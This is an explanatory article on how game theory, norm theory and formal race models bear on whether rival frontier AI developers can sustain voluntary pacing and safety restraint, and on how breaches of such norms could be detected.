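# Sustaining cooperative norms among AI developers through sanctions and institutions

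## What a cooperative norm among rival AI developers is

A cooperative norm among AI developers is a shared rule of restraint that each company follows as long as enough of its rivals follow it and expect the company to do the same. Such a rule might require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to slow down when safety work falls behind. A company that skips the tests ships earlier and can take customers and investment from rivals that are still testing. Most of the tools for analysing this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

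These norms concern frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. In the United States they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI; Chinese rivals are not far behind.

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need more time. But they also wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 2 August the statement had 1,324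 signatures, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they wanted the ability to slow down and did not call for a pause. They disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned approach seemed better than a panicked one. The signers also did not commit their employers. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea when CNN asked them, while Meta declined to comment.

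### The conditions for a norm

The signers were willing to accept restraint if others accepted it too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account of norms on this kind of conditional willingness. In *The Rules We Live By*, she considers situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to obey it provided they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is a member's belief that enough others obey the rule, and the normative expectation is her belief that enough others think she ought to obey it. Some members also need the prospect of reward or punishment.

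According to Bicchieri, a norm exists once enough people have the conditional preference, but they follow it only while both expectations are in place. By this standard, pacing was not yet a norm in July 2026. The signers, at least as individuals, were willing to slow down, but no rule specified when a company should do so or by how much, so nobody could form an expectation about who was complying.

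Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules and adds that people usually can't trace such rules to a particular moment. Developers' norms have known drafters and dates. Her conditions still apply to them, because those conditions concern what people expect and prefer, regardless of how the rule began. But when developers sign a new rule, they don't yet have the empirical expectation that others will follow it, which in her account develops from watching others comply over a long period.

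Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, objects that rational-choice theories of this type cannot fully explain why norms motivate people. The objection is probably weaker for companies than for individuals. A board usually deliberates about a costly restraint, and Bicchieri herself expects people to deliberate rather than follow habit when the stakes are high and someone must answer for the choice.

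### A test case: admitting outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that this was a great idea "and we will do the same", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. The pledge is a useful example for distinguishing a cooperative norm from similar kinds of rule.

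Taken alone, Anthropic's pledge is a private policy, which the company sets for itself and can change without anyone else's agreement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stressed this aspect, noting that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and what they can tell the public. Whether the pledge is more than a policy depends on what Anthropic would do if OpenAI stopped admitting evaluators. If Anthropic would continue because it finds the evaluations useful, it is following a policy. If it would continue because it thinks they are right, it is following something closer to a moral rule. Bicchieri distinguishes moral rules from social norms by the excuses they allow, since the fact that everybody else had stopped is a reasonable defence for dropping a social norm but not for breaking a moral rule.

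After the pledge, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which also argues that the terms fall short of the access Altman had promised. A contract gives enforceable rights only to its parties, in this case OpenAI and its assessors, so Anthropic would have no claim if OpenAI let the agreements lapse. A contract can also restrict what evaluators disclose. One that reporters saw for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

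A law would bind every developer within its scope, including those that had promised nothing, and would set a penalty for breaking it. The document that executives of six companies signed at the White House in September did neither. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that its steps were voluntary and it signalled no regulation for now. Anthropic has proposed a legal version of this pledge, which would require the developers it covers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reports.

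A convention, by contrast, is what the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 as a solution to a coordination problem, in which people want to match one another and there is more than one good way to do it. Some groups shake hands in greeting and others bow. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition in full. Everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and wants the rest to conform so long as nearly all do, and some other regularity would have served instead. A common format for evaluators' reports could be such a convention, since no developer gains much from using a different format when the others share one. Admitting evaluators at all is different, because a developer can gain by refusing while its rivals let them in. It guards its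 secrets and saves its researchers' time.

The pledge becomes a cooperative norm if OpenAI admits evaluators partly because Anthropic does, and because it believes that Anthropic and the others think it should, while Anthropic reasons the same way about OpenAI. Altman's reply is consistent with such a norm, but also with imitation or public relations. Observers could tell which it was only after one company had broken the pledge and the others had to decide whether to keep it. The same practice can be a norm between the developers, a policy inside each company and a contract with the evaluators at the same time.

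### Two games with different remedies

Two developers can each be careful or race. The numbers below show how much each developer values the outcome, all things considered. In the right-hand column, if one or both developers race, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses everything, which counts as 0.

| What the developers do | Payoffs without the hazard | Payoffs with the hazard |
|---|---|---|
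| Both are careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other is careful | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 0.5 each |

Without the hazard, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to race.

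The 50 percent risk is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's conduct imposes on all. It halves the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, below the 3 that a developer gets by matching a careful rival, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that became careful while its rival raced would drop from 0.5 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hunt it, while any one of them can catch a hare alone.

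The signers' sentence about competitive pressure is true of both games, because a developer that is careful alone gets 0 in both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation the classic prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, a reason for signing that makes more sense in an assurance game. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

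In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by racing, which yields 5. Making care the better choice requires changing the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 2 for racing, unless the prospect of future dealings is enough to deter it. In the assurance game, a developer does better by being careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. Care then yields an expected 3*p*, and racing yields 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so care is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Credible evidence about the rival's conduct can raise a developer's estimate of *p* above that threshold. A penalty for racing also helps, and it can be much smaller than in the prisoner's dilemma, since anything above 0.5 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

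With more rivals, it is harder for developers to assure each other that they will be careful. Suppose there are six developers, and one that races spoils the outcome for the careful ones, as in the table. Each developer then needs better than even odds that all five others are careful. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 87 percent sure of each.

The result also depends on how large each developer believes the hazard to be. With these payoffs, mutual care is an equilibrium only if both developers put the hazard above 40 percent. A developer that estimates 30 percent values racing alone at 3.5 and will race. A rival that estimates 50 percent, and knows that the first developer will race, will race too, because racing then pays 0.5 and taking care pays 0. Two companies that both fear a disaster can still race because they disagree about how likely it is. A bigger prize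 has a similar effect. If racing alone paid 7 instead of 5, it would still be worth 3.5 at a 50 percent hazard, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

Even in the assurance game, care is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because Lewis requires a convention to have an alternative that could also be a convention. Racing does not qualify, since those who follow a convention must want others to follow it too, and a racing developer would rather have a careful rival (a payoff of 2.5) than a racing one (0.5). The philosopher Seumas Miller used the stag hunt to make a similar argument and concluded that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative at all.

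Bicchieri describes another way out of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperative norm changes the players' preferences. People who follow the norm rank mutual cooperation first, and they would rather see both players defect than cheat a cooperator themselves. For them the dilemma becomes a coordination game, even though the money and risk stay the same. The change is fragile, because a follower who meets a defection lowers her estimate of how many others follow the norm and may go back to playing the original game.

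### Five factors that favour cooperation

An early general account of what tips developers towards cooperation came from three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In their model a developer cooperates when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. The payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. The five factors correspond to the five letters, and the payoffs above supply values for each.

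| Factor | What it means | Without the hazard | With the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is high | no *p* is high enough | *p* must exceed 0.5 |
| Shared upside | *a* is high | 3 | 3 |
| Low exposure | cooperating alone costs little, so *b* is not too low | 0 | 0 |
| Low advantage | *c* is low | 5 | 2.5 |
| Shared downside | *d* is low | 1 | 0.5 |

The hazard reduces what a developer gains by defecting while others cooperate (advantage) and increases what each loses if all defect (shared downside). It does not reduce what a developer loses by cooperating while others defect (exposure), so a developer in the assurance game, or stag hunt, still has reason to fear going first. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, so a body that does not know which game the developers are in can safely plan for the prisoner's dilemma,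 the harder of the two, if it has the means.

The factors affect one another. When a rival has better incentives to cooperate, a developer has more reason to trust it, and visible trust tends to invite trust in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small lead is worth more when the field is tight, and each company knows that its rivals see this too. The three researchers recommend openness in steps, with each company revealing a little more as the others do, so that the temptation to defect at any one step stays small. They do not ask companies to stop competing, since developers can hold to a common level of safety work and still compete on everything else.

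Their argument assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that this may be wrong, because latecomers in many markets do well by learning from the leader. They also argue that drug companies, which gain from speed too, have not raced to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for them.

Later formal work focused on low advantage and shared downside. Evolutionary models of the AI race represent the first as the lead a developer gains by skipping safety work, and the second as the chance of disaster that comes with skipping it. The 2019 model simplifies real development in ways the paper itself lists: care comes in degrees, a company can neglect safety without having decided to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

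## When self-interest alone sustains restraint

The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section assumed that two developers choose once. Real developers release models every few months and watch what their rivals release, so one that races today may suffer for it later. That prospect can make restraint self-enforcing, meaning that developers' own incentives sustain it without an outside authority.

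### The repeated dilemma

Take the earlier payoffs without the hazard (3 each for mutual care, 5 and 0 when one races alone, 1 each for mutual racing). Suppose each developer starts out careful, stays careful as long as both have been, and races forever after any breach. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *w* be the continuation weight, or how much the next round counts against this one. Staying careful pays 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Racing pays 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). A developer therefore has no reason to race if

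3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a developer gains in the round when it breaks the norm. The denominator is how far its payoff falls once its rival races too. A higher payoff from racing alone raises the threshold. If that payoff were 7, the weight would have to reach two thirds.

The threat behind the grim trigger is credible because mutual racing is an equilibrium of the single round. The economist James Friedman proved that patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to such an equilibrium by threatening to return to it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes this result and adds a dilemma in which players defect in every round if the weight they place on future payoffs is below one half. Cooperation becomes possible at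 exactly one half.

The continuation weight is patience multiplied by the chance that the rivalry continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether players discount the future because they are impatient or because it may never come. Suppose a developer values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's. Restraint holds if it sees a 60 percent chance that the rivalry will continue, which gives a weight of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, but fails at 50 percent, where the weight is 0.475. The break-even chance is about 53 percent, so even very patient companies will race if they think the contest is about to be settled. AI developers have some reason to think so, since the first to automate AI research might gain a lead its rivals can never close.

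People in laboratory games respond to the future in roughly this way, cooperating more in repeated dilemmas than in single ones and more as the chance of another round rises, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017). But a weight above the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, because a player must also believe that the other is willing to cooperate. Suppose the rival is either playing the grim trigger or intending to race from the start. With the payoffs above, a developer should begin carefully only if it puts the probability of the grim trigger at (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1) or more. That is 61 percent when the weight is 0.57 and 6 percent when it is 0.9. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) applied a measure of this kind to data on 996 participants in 18 experimental treatments and found less cooperation where players needed more confidence in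 each other.

### A race that both sides expect to end

If the developers know they will meet exactly ten times, both will race in round ten because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they will race in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation however patient the developers are.

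People seldom follow the argument to its conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. One explanation, which Fudenberg and Maskin discuss, is that players are not quite sure of each other's motives. Even a selfish player may do well to cooperate for a time if there is a small chance that its rival will cooperate until someone betrays it.

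The AI race has no announced last round, but the philosophers Becker and Cudd observed that backward induction can start without one, as long as the players know that the chance of continuing will eventually fall too low to sustain cooperation and stay there. If two developers put this chance at 90 percent today but expect it to drop below 50 percent in three years, as AI takes over more of the research, both can see that restraint will fail in year three. Neither then has a self-interested reason to hold back in year two. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so restraint fails today even though the current chance is far above the threshold.

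The argument assumes that each developer calculates the date at which restraint will fail, believes that its rival has calculated the same date, and believes that the rival expects it to reason this way. The encyclopedia considers these assumptions implausible. If so, uncertainty about the finish helps protect restraint, and a confident forecast shared by all developers could damage it.

### Many stable outcomes

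Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of what economists call the folk theorem. They showed that if two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can be sustained in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. For three or more players, they add a condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

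In the example, a developer can guarantee itself 1 per round by always racing. Permanent care, which gives each developer 3, is therefore one of the stable outcomes. In another, both are careful for two rounds and only the stronger developer races in the third, which gives it an average of 3.67 per round and its rival 2. The rival accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. It is also stable for both developers to race every second round, or all the time. Rasmusen (1992) shows that almost any behaviour observed over a finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game is consistent with equilibrium.

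The folk theorem shows that self-interest can sustain a cooperative norm among developers. It does not show that self-interest will do so, or that the norm will be good. Which equilibrium developers reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

### Races with a risk of disaster

Unlike a repeated dilemma, where every round starts afresh, a technology race allows leads to accumulate, and a disaster can end the game. Formal work on such races in AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster is more likely the less safety that team kept.

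If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is how much each team minds another's success, and *μ* is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the two teams know each other's capability, their probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Each team chooses only once in this model, so none can respond to another's choice, as a grim trigger would require.

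In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh added the possibility of response. Two developers each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither developer is above the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that is constant or grows with that developer's distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good. Until then, a developer's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when both advance together.

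The racing strategy is to always go at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the state of the race. Two tied developers race while they are below the threshold and move along it at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one developer is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader advances to its preferred distance above the threshold and then waits.

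To compare the strategies, Fudenberg and Koh convert the growing danger of a race into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the true, changing rate. Two losses from slowing down divide the possible values of this hazard into three regions. If both developers pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A developer that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress still affects it in full. The example in the last column uses *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1.

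| Effective hazard | What is stable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; permanent pacing along the threshold is not | below 0.5 |
| Between the two costs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; racing at all times is not | above 1 |

The middle region is a dynamic version of the assurance game. Both developers would rather pace than race, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one developer has a small lead and is right at the threshold. Against a rival that always races, the leader's payoff per unit of initial profit is 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. It therefore races, although it would have slowed down if it had expected its rival to pace. In the top region, the danger is large enough that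 a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds a similar pattern. Mutual restraint depends on trust in one range, and in another a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win pauses alone.

A higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patient developers all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises linearly with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the developers can. If safety is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up means so much lost growth and continued exposure that even developers following the pacing strategy race. By this reasoning, restraint has to begin before the gap grows too wide.

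In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can also use a grim trigger, the threat to race forever after a breach. As long as the hazard never rises above the cost of slowing alone, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each developer prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability. Under certain conditions, though, both developers could earn more than they would from pacing by taking turns to push past the threshold, with each tolerating the other's risky turn because its own comes later. The developers in the model care only about their profits, so self-enforcing cooperation between them need not be safe for anyone else.

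### Hidden capabilities

The model so far assumes that each developer sees its rival's capability immediately, but companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between when a developer builds a capability and when its rival can observe it. A developer that has promised to pace can secretly race during the lag and build a lead. The rival can no longer close the gap when it finds out and starts racing, and the cheater keeps its extra profit until a disaster occurs.

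Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the table's example, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Pacing survives no lag if that hazard is below 0.5, and any lag if it is at least 1. Between those values, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at 0.9, where 1 is the time a racing developer needs to gain one unit of capability. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is real but moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

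Better monitoring can sometimes undermine restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a developer that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever is an equilibrium. If it travels faster, each developer would prefer to stop second, because it can then wait for proof that the other has stopped. When developers are only moderately sure that their rival is rational, an improvement in monitoring can make waiting attractive and destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though further improvement restores that equilibrium.

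Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it made them safer. The results differ largely because teams in the first model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly, so they can also use it to catch a breach and respond.

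### The prize and the uncounted hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to calculate how much faster developers go than they would under a rule that bound them all. The model covers what the paper calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides at the outset what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower research means more months at each level of danger, but it also lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys what all of them stand to gain.

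Developers in this model race for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. First, they compete for a commercial prize, and a developer a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it. Second, each developer ignores part of the hazard it creates, so with three developers, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

Gan combines both reasons into a hurdle, the smallest cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. For *N* developers the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly the contest rewards a head start, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, of which 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from the hazard each developer leaves out of its own calculation, and 7.5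 from the contest. Under a common rule all developers arrive together, so none gains a head start. The industry then counts the whole hazard and accepts another month of delay for a cut of only 0.25 percent.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
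| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row maximises the developers' joint payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's losses. So in this model, even a purely self-interested industry would still want to take nearly four times as long as it does when racing.

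How much of the danger in the table comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers come to count the full hazard of their own research. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 percent. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of hazard reinforce each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard in effect gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize.

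If the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, adding developers makes each one race harder, because each takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. If every additional developer brings its own hazard instead, each developer may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

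Open publication has the opposite effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of advancing their shared frontier. Racing developers would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

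Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three developers adopts the common rule's research share alone, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a case in which restraint backfires. When a leader slows down under either of two pacing rules chosen without regard to a follower that keeps racing, the total probability of catastrophe rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under one rule and 87 percent under the other, because the follower has time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. However, limiting the leader's capability research to 2.5 percent of its computing power lowers the total to 57 percent.

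Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, racing developers would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power away from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Audits that made safety research more productive would also help, but developers would offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by going faster.

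These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model adds the comparison with the other arrangements, parts of which are quite stable. If the full-speed takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 4 percent.

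Other results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 percent. If racing carries a probability below about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to push developers past the assumed racing speed without any contest. How fast safety knowledge accumulates matters even more. If it did not accumulate over time, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the danger, so racing developers would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

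### Why the models differ on voluntary restraint

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which developers would pace without any outside authority. The conclusions differ mainly because developers in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival's breach by speeding up. Gan acknowledges that strategies which respond to observed leads could change the results. The failure of pledges therefore depends partly on this assumption and does not show that a pledge would fail among developers that watched each other closely.

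The models also differ on who creates the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable developer creates risk, and safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the developers do. The leader can therefore remove the risk by itself while it stays ahead. In Gan's model, every developer adds to the risk, which is one reason a single developer's restraint achieves so little.

Fudenberg and Koh's race, however, has no finish. Developers earn profits until a disaster occurs, so one that breaks the norm always has future profits to lose. Gan's race ends with a prize, and the model includes no danger after that. Neither model combines a finish with rivals that respond to each other. In a race that had both, the threat to resume racing would deter less as the finish approached, much as it does before a known last round. If AI development has such a finish, the middle region in which Fudenberg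 and Koh find that pacing can sustain itself is probably narrower than their model implies, and it would shrink with time.

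## Detecting a breach

The threat to race after a breach deters a developer only if its rival finds out about the breach in time. In the repeated dilemma, the rival noticed after one round. Suppose it needs *k* rounds instead. A developer that races then collects 5 in each of those rounds, because its rival is still being careful, and 1 in every later round. Steady care pays 3 throughout, so the developer has no reason to race if

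3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5(1 − *w*ᵏ)/(1 − *w*) + *w*ᵏ/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The continuation weight must be at least 0.5 if a breach stays hidden for one round, 0.79 for three rounds and 0.89 for six. At these thresholds, a payoff when the punishment begins counts half as much as one today. A developer with a weight of 0.57, as in the earlier example, keeps the norm if its rival notices after one round but breaks it if the rival takes two. The threshold is probably higher in a real race, since a cheater can keep the lead it built in secret, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

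Monitoring can sustain restraint without detecting every breach. If monitoring detects a breach with probability *q* in each round, restraint holds for a developer with weight *w* when *q* is at least (1 − *w*)/*w*. This minimum is 11 percent for a weight of 0.9 and 75 percent for a weight of 0.57.

Both calculations assume that the careful developer learns nothing from its own results, although its payoff drops from 3 to 0 when its rival races. In practice it would notice the drop but might not know the cause. Customers could have left because the rival skipped its safety tests, or because the rival had a better idea.

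### Punishing on a noisy signal

Economists first studied this problem in price cartels. A cartel harms its customers, whereas a safety norm is meant to protect people, but the members of both have to check that the others comply. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler pointed out that a cartel member seldom sees a rival's secret discount. It has to infer one from the customers it loses, but it also loses some by chance. Stigler thought sealed bids opened in public were the ideal way to catch price-cutters, because everyone sees who offered what.

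In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter model how firms can collude without such a record. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms set a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all stop restricting output for a fixed period before restricting it again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that every one of these price wars was caused by weak demand. They must carry them out anyway, because firms would cheat if low prices went unpunished.

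The same logic applies to the two developers. Suppose the continuation weight is 0.9 and both see an alarm with probability 60 percent in a round when one of them races. The alarm also sometimes sounds when both are careful. After an alarm, both race for a set number of rounds and then go back to being careful.

| Chance of a false alarm per round | Shortest punishment that deters racing | Average payoff per round, discounted |
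|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 rounds | 3.00 |
| 10% | 4 rounds | 2.53 |
| 20% | 8 rounds | 1.99 |
| 25% | none is long enough | 1.00 (both always race) |

In general, punishment deters cheating if *wA*(*h* − 2*f*) ≥ 1, where *h* is the chance of an alarm after a breach, *f* is the chance of a false alarm, and *A* is the discounted length of the punishment (1 + *w* + *w*² and so on, with one term for each round). False alarms count twice because they punish developers that kept the norm and also make the cooperation that a cheater puts at risk less valuable. A longer punishment deters more but wastes more when the alarm is false. With a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, racing forever after the first alarm would also deter cheating, but it would cut the average payoff from 2.53 to 2.05.

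### What rivals can observe

The public first sees a new model when it is released, but its developer may have used it internally for months by then. Outside testing before release does not solve this problem. In September 2026, for example, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of remote access (METR, 2026). METR said the tests were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

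Public releases can also give a false picture of how fast a company is progressing. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump. The unreleased models ruled that out. Using internal data, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had finished training one of the models behind this estimate in July and two more by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the oldest had existed for more than three months when METR described it.

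Computing capacity is harder to hide, because large data centres take a long time to build and satellites can photograph them. But an observer cannot tell from their size whether the chips inside are training a model, testing it or serving customers. A rival that watched only for new chips would also have missed Anthropic's acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research.

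Outsiders usually learn about training runs only from the company itself. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. A rival can't easily confirm such a slowdown or tell whether the reason was caution or a technical fault. This makes pacing hard to verify, because it consists largely of postponing training runs.

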